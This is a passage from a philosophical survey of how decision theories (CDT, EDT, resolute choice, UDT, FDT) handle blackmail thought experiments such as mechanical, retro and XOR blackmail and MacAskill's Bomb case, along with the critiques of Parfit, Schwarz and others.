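The results differ if she faces many blackmailers. Her policy is then worth keeping only if it saves her from 999 other demands of $1,000, and the same is true of a refusal meant to build a reputation. But a follower of CDT can count only future demands that this refusal would prevent, whereas Gauthier lets the agent count demands that her policy has already averted, even though she can no longer affect them.

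Someone who makes threats can also keep them small enough for her policy to survive a failure, whereas someone who resists threats has no control over what others threaten to do. If her policy of resistance has to make an exception for apocalyptic threats, a blackmailer who knows this can make an apocalyptic threat. Gauthier's theory therefore supports resistance to repeated, moderate extortion, but gives little protection against a blackmailer who asks for $1 and threatens ruin.

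His limits on rational threats do not help the victim much either. By his test, the blackmailer could not rationally publish the secret herself after a single failed threat, because publishing it would hurt her too, but she has left that job to a program.

### Resolute choice

Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) gives plans more authority than this. A resolute chooser compares whole plans at the start, including what each would have her do at every later point, and adopts the one with the best prospects. At each later choice, she does what the plan prescribes, even if she would choose differently were she deciding afresh. She can reconsider if something happens that she did not allow for, but bad luck she foresaw is no reason to abandon the plan.

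McClennen contrasts this view with sophisticated choice. A sophisticated chooser works backwards from the last decision. She asks what she will want to do at that point, rules out any plan she would abandon, and picks the best of the rest. If she expects to pay once a letter arrives, she can't use the plan "refuse if a letter comes" unless she finds a way to force herself to follow it.

Suppose that both choosers learn on Sunday about the blackmailer who mistakes a refuser for a payer 0.09% of the time, and that a bank will block all transfers for $50. The sophisticated chooser buys the block and loses $950 on average, including the fee, instead of the $1,000 she would lose by paying the blackmailer. The resolute chooser decides to refuse without buying the block and loses $900 on average. McClennen's case for resoluteness rests largely on such savings, and he and others also use resoluteness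 to defend some agents against money pumps.

This view is about the standard for judging later acts, not about willpower. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) distinguishes two things that "binding oneself" might mean. An agent might have an extra option, such as the bank block, that settles what will happen later, or she might be the sort of person who always does what she has planned. Meacham points out that the second ability doesn't help someone who follows standard decision theory at every step, since she will carry out a plan only if the theory permits each step. McClennen therefore has to change the standard for judging the later act, and he does so by rejecting separability.

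A further question is whether a resolute agent chooses to refuse. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, is willing to suppose that an ideally rational agent could bind herself, but says that her later self would then execute the plan blindly, like an automaton, without deciding anything. By contrast, Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, says that ordinary decisions about the future seem to have rational authority for the agent, and that she remains in control when she acts on them, rather than a mechanism taking over.

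Ferrero's description fits everyday life better, and it is the one McClennen needs. Decisions normally have some authority, but that does not show that they have enough to justify losing $999,000 when the agent has just checked the sums and can still change her mind.

### Acting as one would have bound oneself to act

Resolute choice requires an earlier resolution, so someone who has never thought about blackmail until the letter arrives has no plan to carry out. Meacham describes a rule that doesn't require an earlier resolution.

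Meacham is responding to Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who in 2004 described cases in which agents who can't bind themselves do badly by following standard decision theory. In one, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time. Each piece is worth eating whatever she does about the others, but if she takes infinitely many she will be expelled from Eden. She takes them all, and ends up nine units of utility worse off than if she had taken none. The three philosophers blame her inability to bind herself, not the theory. Meacham objects that this only tells her she would have been all right in a different situation, when she needs advice for the one she is in.

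He suggests that a rule could tell her to do whatever she would have bound herself to do. He calls this cohesive decision theory. A strategy *S* assigns an act to every decision problem the agent might face, and its value is

CoEU(S) = Σ c₀(w if S) × u₀(w)

where *w* ranges over the ways the world might be, c₀ is the agent's initial degree of belief in each, and u₀ is the utility she initially gave it. She should always do what the strategy with the highest value prescribes. In mechanical blackmail with the 0.09% error rate, "refuse" has a value of −$900 and "pay" a value of −$1,000, so she should refuse, even if she first hears of the blackmailer when she opens the letter. This is close to UDT, which Dai had proposed the year before.

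In that calculation, "if" is read evidentially, so her strategy is evidence of what the blackmailer predicted. Meacham also allows a causal reading, which can reverse the verdict. He notes that in Newcomb's problem, a follower of CDT who can bind herself will still take both boxes if the predictor made his forecast before she was born, because nothing she does can influence it. Similarly, if the blackmailer relied on records from before the agent's birth, her strategy can't causally affect whether she gets a letter, so she should pay under the causal version of the rule. She will refuse in every such case only if she takes into account a non-causal link between her strategy and the blackmailer's prediction.

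Meacham offers the rule mainly to show that not every theory leads agents like Eve to disaster, and he acknowledges that it has odd results. For example, an alcoholic may expect to start drinking if she goes to a bar. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so under the rule she should go, even though she will probably drink. It is also unclear which beliefs c₀ stands for. An agent's actual first beliefs, perhaps from infancy, seem an arbitrary choice. Meacham prefers the beliefs the agent ought to have if she had no evidence, but philosophers disagree about whether only one such set of beliefs is rational.

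Schwarz groups Meacham's rule with FDT and raises a problem for the argument that we should follow either because its followers do well. In a case he calls "Newcomb's Revenge", a demon puts $1,000,000 in an opaque box only for people who would take *both* boxes in Newcomb's problem. Everyone in the demon's game takes both boxes, but those who would take one box in the original problem get $1,000 and the others get $1,001,000. Which disposition earns more depends on which predictor one is more likely to meet. Meacham's rule can accommodate this, since c₀ covers both possibilities, but the case for refusing blackmail then depends on how likely the agent initially thought it was that someone would punish refusers.

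### Whether Parfit's reply works against all three

Parfit's objection to Gauthier is partly about time. In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier accepted that the man on the desert island should ignore the bomber's threat and die, because it had been rational to become a threat-ignorer. He later required that the agent still have reason to think that acquiring the disposition made her life go better. Parfit supposes that ignoring threats once saved the man's life, and that a rescue party has just landed on the beach. If the man hands over the coconut, he will soon be free. Gauthier would have to agree that it is now rational for the man to get rid of the disposition if he can, so it is hard to see why the man should die by acting on it because it once saved him.

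Gauthier could say that acting on a disposition is rational only while having it is useful. But then it would be rational to break any promise that one could break quickly and secretly, and he would lose his defence of keeping agreements. The policy test in *Assure and Threaten* is open to the same objection because it also counts past benefits. An agent who has avoided 999 demands would have to accept ruin because of those past benefits.

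McClennen and Meacham have a better reply here, since neither appeals to gratitude for past benefits. The man's plan can be to ignore threats until rescuers arrive, so he can then give up the coconut without abandoning the plan. Parfit can stipulate that any such exception would have made the plan useless, as he does for Gauthier's disposition. Both views would then require the man to die in sight of his rescuers, though Meacham's would do so only if this was the best strategy by the man's initial beliefs. McClennen and Meacham can accept this without contradicting themselves, but it is very hard to accept.

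Parfit's case of a drugged householder who burns his manuscripts because he wants to keep them is an objection only to Gauthier. If the robber leaves because he has seen the householder take the drug, the householder's best plan is to take it and not burn the manuscripts. The drug may prevent him from following that plan, but McClennen and Meacham don't have to call the burning rational, because no good plan includes it.

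Parfit's point that a belief about rationality can be useful and false applies more to McClennen than to Meacham. If the main argument for resolute choice is that resolute people do better, Parfit can agree that they do and still deny that their acts are rational when those acts leave them worse off. Meacham instead thinks a decision rule is justified to the extent that it gives intuitively correct verdicts, so he can ignore Parfit's demon, but he has to count the coconut case as evidence against his rule. When critics ask why an agent should act on her initial beliefs instead of her current ones, he replies that they are assuming the standard theory. He adds that the best strategy already takes account of what she has learned, because it can prescribe different acts for different evidence.

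## How updateless and functional decision theory refuse blackmail

Meacham's rule protects an agent from a blackmailer who relies on very old records only if she is allowed to consider non-causal links. Agents who follow updateless decision theory (UDT) or functional decision theory (FDT) routinely consider such links.

### The updateless rule

In a comment on a later post, *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai gives anthropic reasoning, rather than blackmail, as the original reason for thinking in an updateless direction. Anthropic reasoning concerns what someone should infer from the fact that she exists and is observing something, which becomes difficult when there may be several copies of her. Dai's *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* begins with a puzzle of this kind, Sleeping Beauty. Experimenters wake a sleeper once or twice, depending on a coin toss, and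 she never remembers an earlier waking. The puzzle is what probability she should assign to heads when she wakes. Dai also had a more immediate motive in 2009, because the existing theories kept running into paradoxes and Yudkowsky seemed unlikely to publish his own alternative soon.

Under Dai's rule, the agent chooses one output for all her copies, so she doesn't have to work out which copy she is. *Another attempt to explain UDT* says, "You're all your copies at once." For this purpose, a blackmailer who predicts the agent by running an accurate model of her is running one more copy.

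In its later form, the theory applies to whole policies. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the value of a policy *f* as

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

Here *E* ranges over the ways the world might go, U(E) is the utility of *E*, and M(f, E) is how probable the agent thinks *E* is if she follows policy *f*, based on her beliefs before any observation. Before observing anything, she finds the policy with the highest value. When she receives an observation, she does whatever that policy prescribes for it.

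Dai's first version, now called UDT 1.0, instead chose an output only for the observation the agent had actually received. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* gives an example of how this can fail. Someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers her a choice of $10 or $20. He also simulates what she would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and gives her nothing if the two choices differ. If she expects that she would have taken $10 after the other result, UDT 1.0 has her take $10 now. An agent who chooses a complete policy takes $20 either way.

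Despite the name, an updateless agent can respond to evidence, because its policy can prescribe different acts for different observations. *Towards a New Decision Theory* gives the example of an urn with five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the algorithm states the probability that the next ball is red, and more accurate forecasts score better. The best policy is to state the proportion of red balls among those remaining, which is also what an agent who updated on each draw would do. The two kinds of agent choose differently only when the choice made after one observation affects what happens in cases where the agent does not make that observation.

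In mechanical blackmail, what the agent would do with a letter affects whether she gets one. If the predictor is perfect, the policy of paying if a letter comes loses $1,000, and the policy of refusing loses nothing. An agent who follows UDT therefore refuses. She knows that the letter has come, but she does not use this knowledge to exclude the case in which it never came.

### The functional rule

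FDT reaches the same answer by modifying CDT. Yudkowsky and Soares use a notation for cause and effect developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which arrows on a graph show which variables depend on which. The expression do(Act = a) means setting the variable "Act" to *a*, recalculating everything that the arrows lead to from there, and leaving everything else as it was. Yudkowsky and Soares write CDT as

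CDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

P stands for the agent's probabilities, G for her graph, x for what she has observed and V for the value of the outcome. "Argmaxₐ" picks out the act *a* for which the expected value that follows is highest. FDT replaces this with

FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

The FDT(P, G, x) inside the brackets is a variable in the agent's model that represents the output of her decision procedure for the observation *x*. A follower of FDT supposes that her procedure returns a different answer and that every accurate prediction of it changes too, whereas a follower of CDT supposes that her body does something different while everyone's predictions of her stay the same.

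The second formula also lacks the condition "Obs = x". The agent uses her observation to identify which variable to set, because her procedure may return one answer if she receives a letter and another if she doesn't. But she does not hold the observation fixed when she works out what would follow.

Yudkowsky and Soares use three imaginary agents in their examples: Eve, who uses EDT; Carl, who uses CDT; and Fiona, who uses FDT. Fiona's model of mechanical blackmail contains one variable for what her procedure returns if she gets a letter and another for what it returns if she does not. The blackmailer decides whether to send a letter based on the first variable. This decision determines which variable controls what Fiona does, because she acts on the first only if she receives a letter.

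When the letter arrives, Fiona looks at the variable for that observation. She first sets it to "pay". In her model, the blackmailer predicts payment and starts the program, the letter comes, and Fiona wires the money, losing $1,000. Next she sets the variable to "refuse". The blackmailer now predicts refusal and leaves the program alone, so no letter comes and Fiona loses nothing. The second result is better, so she refuses.

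When Carl supposes that he refuses, he changes only his act, so the program is still running. When Fiona supposes that she refuses, she considers a world in which nobody sent the letter she is holding. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, and hold that an agent should allow that she might have observed something else if she had chosen differently. Fiona also has to suppose that a fixed mathematical function returns an answer it does not return, which is harder to make sense of than supposing that her hand moved differently. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody yet has a general method for working out what depends on such a function, and call this perhaps the largest open problem for the theory.

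Fiona does not want to follow CDT just this once. She reasons that if her decision procedure switched to CDT when a letter arrived, she would pay, and so blackmailers would send her letters.

The formula above chooses an act for one observation at a time, as UDT 1.0 does. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that chooses a whole policy, but as far as they can tell, the difference matters only in problems with several agents. In mechanical blackmail only one observation calls for a decision, so UDT and both versions of FDT lead to the same calculation. UDT and FDT differ more in how they treat the link to the predictor. LessWrong describes UDT as closer to EDT here, since Dai hoped to treat the agent's output as evidence about a world whose mathematical facts the agent does not fully know, whereas Fiona relies on a graph.

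### How accurate the blackmailer has to be

Neither theory says that one should never pay. Suppose that the blackmailer errs at rate *e* in both directions, so that she wrongly sends letters to a fraction *e* of refusers and wrongly spares the same fraction of payers. Then

EU(pay) = −$1,000 × (1 − e)

EU(refuse) = −$1,000,000 × e

Refusing is better only when 1,000,000e is less than 1,000(1 − e), which means that *e* must be below 1/1001, or just under 0.1%. (Yudkowsky and Soares's own figures put the threshold at exactly 0.1%, because they assume that payers always get a letter.)

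If the blackmailer's error rate *e* is 0.01%, refusers lose $100 on average and payers lose $999.90, so Fiona refuses. If *e* is 1%, refusers lose $10,000 and payers lose $990, so she pays. Predicting people with 99% accuracy would be remarkable, but a follower of FDT would still pay a blackmailer that accurate, just as Carl does.

In Newcomb's problem, the same accuracy is far more than enough. Against a predictor who is right 99% of the time, Fiona expects $990,000 from taking only the opaque box and $11,000 from taking both. She would have reason to take only the opaque box even if the predictor were right just 51% of the time. Refusing blackmail requires a more accurate predictor because she risks $1,000,000 to save $1,000, whereas in Newcomb's problem she gives up $1,000 for a chance at $1,000,000.

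The threshold can be put in a form that covers other kinds of error as well. Refusing is the better policy when

P(letter if she would pay) / P(letter if she would refuse) > harm / demand

In mechanical blackmail, the harm is a thousand times the demand, so refusing is better than paying only if payers are more than a thousand times as likely as refusers to get a letter. In the stock-market case, the demand is $100 million and the loss is $150 million, so payers need only be more than one and a half times as likely to be targeted. If the researcher errs equally often in both directions, he only has to be right more than 60% of the time. If a blackmailer ignores her predictions and threatens everyone alike, paying is better whenever the demand is smaller than the harm.

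The agent doesn't need to know how common blackmailers are to use this test. If she has only a one in a million chance of ever meeting this one, both average losses are a million times smaller, so the same one is still smaller.

So the advice applies only when the predictor is extraordinarily good, such as someone who can run a copy of the agent's program, or when the demand is a large part of the threatened harm. An ordinary human blackmailer who asks for a small sum to keep a ruinous secret meets neither condition. The calculation also implies that a blackmailer can do better by being a worse predictor, which is awkward for anyone who hopes that it will discourage blackmail. A blackmailer known to be 99.99% accurate gets nothing from Fiona and occasionally incriminates herself by mistake. If she were known to be only 99% accurate, Fiona would pay, and the blackmailer would collect $990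 on average.

### Counterfactual blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein call the stock-market case "counterfactual blackmail" and use it to distinguish choosing acts from choosing policies. Suppose the researcher predicts perfectly. If the trading program chooses between acts, it takes the release of the virus as given and pays. The researcher foresees this, so he releases the virus.

If the program chooses between policies, it compares paying whenever someone releases such a virus with refusing whenever someone does. The policy of paying loses $100 million, while refusing loses nothing because the researcher then never releases the virus. The program can keep its cause-and-effect reasoning as long as it applies it to policies and doesn't first assume that the virus is out.

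Soares and Fallenstein point out that a designer who follows CDT and expects researchers like this one will build a program that refuses, because her design affects what they predict. Yet after the release, CDT recommends that the program pay.

They also make a general argument that choosing policies is at least as good as choosing acts. One available policy is to do whatever looks best after each observation, so an agent who chooses policies can always imitate one who chooses acts. The reverse is not true, because an agent who always does what looks best after the release cannot refuse. The argument is correct if "good" means good on average by the agent's beliefs before any observation. But Schwarz would deny that a victim who already has a letter should care about that average, and the argument gives no reason why the victim should.

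### Blackmail that began too early

A second version of the stock-market case shows that choosing policies is sometimes not enough. In what Soares and Fallenstein call "retro blackmail", the researcher has a copy of the program's *original* source code. After he obtains it, but before he decides whether to release the virus, the program can rewrite itself so that it will refuse. The researcher knows this and uses the original code to predict whether the program will do so.

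CDT gives the program no reason to rewrite itself so that it cannot pay, because the researcher is examining a separate copy, and nothing the program now does to itself can affect what that copy does. In mechanical blackmail, by contrast, the agent would have her bank block transfers because the block causes the blackmailer to expect refusal. If the copy would rewrite itself, the program is safe anyway. If the copy would not, the researcher will release the virus, and a program that has made itself unable to pay will lose $150 million instead of $100 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that a program certain its copy would not rewrite itself would pay up to $49 million to avoid being made proof against blackmail.

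Choosing among policies helps only if the program takes into account that the copy is running the same algorithm on the same information and will therefore reach the same conclusion. A program that counts only physical causes ignores this, because its policy has no causal influence on the copy. A program that takes it into account chooses a policy for both of them. If it chooses to refuse, the researcher sees the copy refuse and leaves the virus alone.

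Soares and Fallenstein describe a procedure that reaches this answer without a graph. It lists the outcomes from best to worst: no loss, a loss of $100 million and a loss of $150 million. For each outcome, starting with the best, it goes through the policies and looks for a proof that the outcome follows if the agent's algorithm selects that policy. It adopts the first policy for which it finds a proof. There is no proof that paying leads to no loss, since a researcher who predicts payment releases the virus. There is a proof for refusing, because the researcher's copy is the same algorithm and would also refuse, so the procedure selects refusal.

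No real computer could run this procedure in full, because it would have to determine whether a proof exists with no limit on how long the search takes. The procedure also requires certainty about outcomes, which is missing when the blackmailer is fallible. Soares and Fallenstein offer it as a definition of the best choice in simple cases and admit it still gives wrong answers for some algorithms.

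### XOR blackmail

The predictor with the termite letter exploits a different weakness. He writes only if the house is sound and the agent will pay, or if it has termites and she won't. If he predicts perfectly, there are four possible results:

| | House is sound | House has termites |
|---|---|---|
| Agent who pays if a letter comes | Letter; loses $1,000 | No letter; loses $1,000,000 |
| Agent who refuses if a letter comes | No letter; loses nothing | Letter; loses $1,000,000 |

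Both agents lose the same amount in the termite column, but the agent who pays is $1,000 worse off in the other. If the probability of termites is *t*, paying therefore costs her $1,000 × (1 − t) on average and never gains her anything.

Eve, who follows EDT, pays anyway. She takes the letter as given, which leaves only two of the four results. She loses $1,000 if she pays and $1,000,000 if she refuses.

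The predictor exploits her through news, without making any threat. The predictor only has to choose when to write, so that someone like her always receives the request for money together with evidence that her house is sound. David Lewis, a defender of CDT, complained that EDT recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news", and in this case a stranger can profit from that policy.

Soares and Fallenstein's original version, "evidential blackmail", shows how expensive paying can be. A stock-trading program assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who knows the truth asks it for $100 million, on the same terms as the termite letter. A program that refuses loses $0.6 million on average, all of it from scandals. A program that pays loses $100.2 million on average, because it also hands over $100 million in the 99.6% of cases with no scandal.

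Defenders of EDT often reply to problems like this that an agent who knows her own inclinations will not treat her act as further evidence. The philosopher Ellery Eells developed this reply, known as the tickle defence, for a case in which a hidden medical condition causes both smoking and cancer. An agent who already feels the urge to smoke learns nothing more about her health from smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this defence does not help Eve, because however well she knows herself, she can infer from the letter that her house is sound if she pays and infested if she does not.

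Carl and Fiona both refuse, but they disagree about what would have happened had they paid. Carl says the letter would still have come and he would have lost another $1,000. When he has termites, that would mean a perfect predictor had made a mistake. Fiona says that if she were someone who pays, the predictor would not have written to her, and she would still have had termites.

### Ignoring observations and counting logical links

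Unlike Carl, Fiona doesn't hold her observation fixed when she compares options, and she counts logical links as well as causal ones. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* separates these two differences by classifying decision theories along two dimensions.

Decision theories can be classified along two dimensions. The first is how the agent works out which outcomes to expect from each option. An evidential agent treats the option as evidence about the outcome. A causal agent treats choosing the option as an intervention and traces its physical effects, and a functional agent does the same in a model that also includes logical effects. The second dimension is whether the agent is updateful, choosing an act given what she has observed, or updateless, choosing a rule for acting without taking her observations as given. Ordinary EDT and CDT are updateful and FDT is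 updateless, which leaves three less familiar theories: updateless EDT, updateless CDT and updateful FDT.

Two examples show that either change can matter without the other. In a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box only if he expects the agent to leave the $1,000 in the first box when she sees the million. All three updateful agents take both boxes because they can see the money, while all three updateless agents take only the second. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of oneself, there is nothing to observe, so being updateless makes no difference. Both causal agents betray the copy because they cannot affect it, and the other four cooperate.

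The same definitions can be applied to blackmail. If the predictors are accurate enough, and the program in retro blackmail has no chance to rewrite itself, the results are as follows:

| Theory | Mechanical or counterfactual blackmail | Retro blackmail | XOR blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| CDT | Pays | Pays | Refuses |
| Updateful FDT | Pays | Pays | Refuses |
| Updateless EDT | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
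| Updateless CDT | Refuses | Pays | Refuses |
| FDT | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

In mechanical and counterfactual blackmail, the agent refuses because she chooses without updating on the letter. Considering the logical links between her choice and the blackmailer's forecast would not make her refuse by itself, because an agent who updates on the letter knows that the program is running, whatever else depends on her choice. An agent using updateless CDT also refuses, as long as her way of deciding physically influences the forecast, for example because the blackmailer has studied her.

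Retro blackmail removes that influence, so a causal agent needs both changes. An evidential agent needs only to become updateless, because her policy is already good evidence of what her copy will do.

In XOR blackmail, CDT refuses even though it has neither feature. Eve goes wrong because she both takes the letter as given and treats her act as evidence about termites. Giving up either one is enough to avoid the mistake. An updateless evidential agent doesn't take the letter as given, so it finds that the probability of termites is *t* whether its policy is to pay or to refuse.

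The entry for updateful FDT is less certain than the others. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* says only that this theory "intuitively" disagrees with EDT about XOR blackmail. This is right if the agent first uses the letter to estimate how likely termites are, then keeps that estimate fixed while she compares her options. If she instead supposed that her procedure returns "pay" before taking account of the letter, she would infer that her house was sound and would pay, as Eve does.

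EDT does worst in the table, but making it updateless is enough for it to refuse in every case. The paper suggests that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, since the two seem to disagree only about problems that many philosophers consider badly defined. Updateless EDT also avoids FDT's largest open problem, because an agent can learn from experience which policies go with which results, without a theory of what depends on a mathematical function. Someone can therefore have a reason to refuse blackmail without believing that she controls the output of an algorithm, though she does have to set aside what she has observed.

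### Counterfactual mugging

The disadvantage of doing so is clearest in counterfactual mugging, a case without any threat, which Vladimir Nesov introduced in March 2009 according to the *Timeline of decision theory*. Omega, an honest and very reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, he gives her $10,000 only if he predicts she would have paid after heads. The coin has landed heads, and Omega asks for the money.

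Dai's 2009 post models this case as a short computer program. A policy of paying loses $100 if the coin lands heads and gains $10,000 if it lands tails, an average gain of $4,950, while a policy of refusing gains nothing. A follower of UDT therefore hands over $100 even when she knows that the coin landed heads and that she will get nothing in return.

Followers of CDT and EDT keep the $100, although both would have agreed to pay if Omega had asked them early enough. According to LessWrong's account, they become unwilling at different points if Omega makes his prediction by scanning the agent and running a simulation. A follower of CDT will commit to paying before the scan, because her commitment affects what Omega copies, but not after it, even if she has not yet seen the coin. A follower of EDT will still commit after the scan, because her choice is evidence of what the simulation does,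 but she refuses once she sees heads.

Omega also needs far less predictive accuracy than the blackmailer. Paying is the better policy if it raises the chance that Omega predicts payment by more than one percentage point. A follower of UDT will therefore give $100 to a predictor who is hardly better than chance, but will not defy a blackmailer who is right 99% of the time.

The two cases also differ in how often the agent loses by following her policy. If a blackmailer has an error rate of 0.01%, only one refuser in ten thousand gets a letter, and the rest benefit from a policy they never have to carry out. In Omega's case, half of those who would pay do lose $100, and anyone who likes the updateless rule because it deters blackmailers has to accept it there too.

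The rule can also make its followers dangerous to others. In an example from LessWrong, Alice tells Bob that she will hunt him down and beat him up if he steals from her, and he then steals a small amount. If Alice follows CDT, she will let it go, because revenge would now only leave her worse off. If she follows UDT, she will carry out the threat, provided that people seldom steal from those who retaliate, which would make the policy worth having.

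## Whether refusing makes sense once the threat has arrived

A victim who refuses because refusers seldom get blackmail letters is giving weight to the possibility of not getting one, even though she already has. Followers of UDT and FDT do this deliberately, and most academic critics think it discredits both theories. Some of these critics also doubt that following FDT is as beneficial as its defenders claim, or that anyone has clearly explained what it recommends.

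### A box with a bomb in it

Blackmail doesn't cleanly test whether refusing makes sense once the threat has arrived, because a victim may also want to spite the blackmailer or discourage the next one. MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) removes these motives in a case called "Bomb". An agent faces two open boxes and must take one. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes that box. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated the agent to see which box she would take. The predictor put a bomb in the left box if the simulation took the right one, and otherwise put nothing there. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion predictions, and left a note saying that she predicted "right" and therefore planted the bomb. The agent has a happy life. She is the last person in the universe,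 and nobody will ever predict her choices again.

Followers of CDT and EDT pay the $100. According to MacAskill, a follower of FDT takes the left box and burns. She reasons that if her procedure returned "left", the simulation would have returned it too, and there would be no bomb.

The arithmetic is the same as for the blackmailer's letter. Let *D* be the amount of money whose loss would be as bad as dying this way. A policy of taking the left box costs *D*/10²⁴ on average, and a policy of taking the right box costs almost exactly $100. So "left" is the better policy unless *D* is more than $10²⁶, about a trillion times what the world produces in a year. People run much larger risks of death for $100 whenever they drive to work. This makes Bomb a clearer test than Schwarz's $1 case, where the blackmailer may not be accurate enough for FDT to recommend refusing.

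MacAskill thinks that FDT violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who knows for certain what state the world is in and what each act would bring her should choose the act that brings her the most. Someone might object that nobody is ever completely certain of such things. MacAskill replies that an agent is certain of whatever counts as her evidence, and that one could state a similar principle for near-certainty.

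In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) adds a case in which following the policy leads to a bad outcome much more often. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor wakes only those who he expects will painfully cut off one of their own legs thirty years later, when doing so will achieve nothing. He is right 99.9% of the time, and waking up is worth far more than a leg. In Bomb, only one follower of FDT in a trillion trillion burns. Here nearly everyone who wakes has to cut off a leg, so a defender can't say that the bad outcome almost never happens. The case has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, which FDT's defenders like to cite. In that case, a driver rescues a man from the desert only if he predicts that the man will pay him once they reach town. Paying the driver seems reasonable to many people, but perhaps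 partly because they feel the man owes him something.

Abram Demski, who works on decision theories of this kind, defends taking the left box in his comments on MacAskill's post. The description of Bomb gives the predictor's error rate, and so includes the other ways things could have gone. Demski thinks we should judge a choice by the probabilities before the agent saw the bomb. By that measure, the odds are a trillion trillion to one that someone disposed to take the left box does better than someone disposed to pay. He compares the critics to a gambler who loses a very favourable bet and then complains that it was a bad bet. If MacAskill had described the bomb and the $100 fee without mentioning a predictor, followers of FDT would pay too.

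The comparison with the gambler is not quite right, because he complains after losing his stake, whereas the agent in Bomb has not yet taken a box. She is more like a gambler who has seen how the dice fell and can still take his money back. Demski could say that only people who wouldn't take it back ever get such good odds. This is true, but MacAskill can agree and still deny that it gives her a reason to take the box that will burn her.

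### Whether the victim could be a prediction

Some defenders of FDT reply that the agent doesn't know the bomb is real. If the predictor ran a detailed simulation in which the simulated agent also saw a bomb, the agent may be unable to tell whether she is real or simulated. The LessWrong user dxu made the same point about blackmail, arguing that Schwarz's description of the case doesn't settle whether "you" are the real victim or a hypothetical one whom the blackmailer is considering, and that if you refuse, you are very probably hypothetical. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he could do would make him hypothetical. He thought he could see what dxu meant, but he didn't see why it was relevant to rational choice.

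The reply works only if the simulated agent saw what the real one sees, and one commenter on MacAskill's post points out that Bomb doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw. If she saw an empty left box, she would have taken it, and the predictor should then have planted no bomb. A real agent who finds a bomb can therefore conclude that the predictor made a mistake. What she would do on finding a bomb had no influence on the prediction, so even under UDT she should pay the $100. The case is a problem for the theory only if the simulated agent also saw a bomb.

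If the agent could be the simulation, the probability that she is depends on which box she is disposed to take. If she would take the right box, the simulated agent sees a bomb and the real one almost always does too, so the odds are about even if she gives the two equal weight. If she would take the left box, the simulated agent still sees a bomb, but the real one sees it only once in a trillion trillion times, so an agent who sees a bomb is almost certainly simulated.

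Suppose instead that she cares about the real agent's life and money, whichever of the two she is, and chooses based on the effects of her act. At even odds, taking the left box has a 50% chance of saving the real agent $100 and a 50% chance of killing that agent, so she should take the right one. If she already expects to take the left box, the risk is negligible and she should take it. Someone who follows FDT can therefore find reassurance in the argument, but someone who would have paid the $100 gets no reason from it to change her mind.

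It also depends on what the simulated agent wants. The same commenter considers an agent who cares only about herself, meaning whoever is now looking at the boxes. If she is simulated, the simulation ends once she chooses, so her choice makes no difference to her. If she is real, the left box will kill her. She should therefore take the right one. UDT cannot represent this sort of selfishness, because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world without marking anyone in them as "me". The commenter thinks this is a problem for UDT as a theory for humans, who plausibly are selfish in this way, but not as a theory for AIs, whose designers need not make them selfish. Another commenter replies that even a selfish person would want to bind herself to the left box before she looked, though she could answer that she hadn't bound herself.

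Bentham's Bulldog also objects that the simulation needn't be conscious, whereas he knows that he is. This is less convincing than it looks, because if the real agent used her consciousness to tell that she was real, and chose differently as a result, an unconscious simulation would predict her choice poorly. A better objection is that many predictors don't simulate anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares let their blackmailer work from notes on scratch paper, so the victim need not worry that she is in a simulation. One could reply that any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious person is itself conscious, but the decision whether to pay would then depend on a very strong claim.

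### Who does better

Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT mainly by arguing that its followers get more of what they want. Whether this is true depends on whom one compares. Suppose a blackmailer faces 10,000 people who would pay and 10,000 who would refuse, and she mistakes a refuser for a payer 0.09% of the time. All the payers get letters and lose $10 million in total, while nine refusers get letters and lose $9 million in total. Refusers do slightly better as a group, but among the people who get letters, each payer loses $1,000 and each refuser loses $1,000,000.

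Schwarz argues in *Why ain'cha rich?* (2021) that we can tell who chose well only by comparing people who face the same choice. He imagines giving a dinner at which followers of CDT order from a five-star menu, while followers of EDT must choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The CDT followers eat better, but this is no evidence for CDT. On his view, people who get a blackmail letter and people who don't also face different choices, so refusers who never got letters are irrelevant to the comparison.

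It is hard to define when two choices are the same without favouring one decision theory. Schwarz holds fixed everything outside the agent's control. Ahmed, who defends EDT, holds fixed what the agent knows when she chooses. Defenders of FDT group together everyone the blackmailer considered. Each method favours its user's theory, and Schwarz admits that he has no neutral argument for his method.

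Long-run results don't settle the dispute between CDT and EDT either. In a case Schwarz takes from Arntzenius, the Yankees win 90% of their games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before the agent bets, a perfect predictor tells her whether her bet will win. A follower of EDT who hears that she will win bets on the Red Sox, because she prefers winning $2 to winning $1. If she hears that she will lose, she also bets on the Red Sox, because she prefers losing $1 to losing $2. She therefore loses an average of 70 cents a game, while a follower of CDT bets on the Yankees and gains an average of 70 cents. If someone recommends EDT because people who take one box in Newcomb's problem get rich, they have to explain why these losses don't count.

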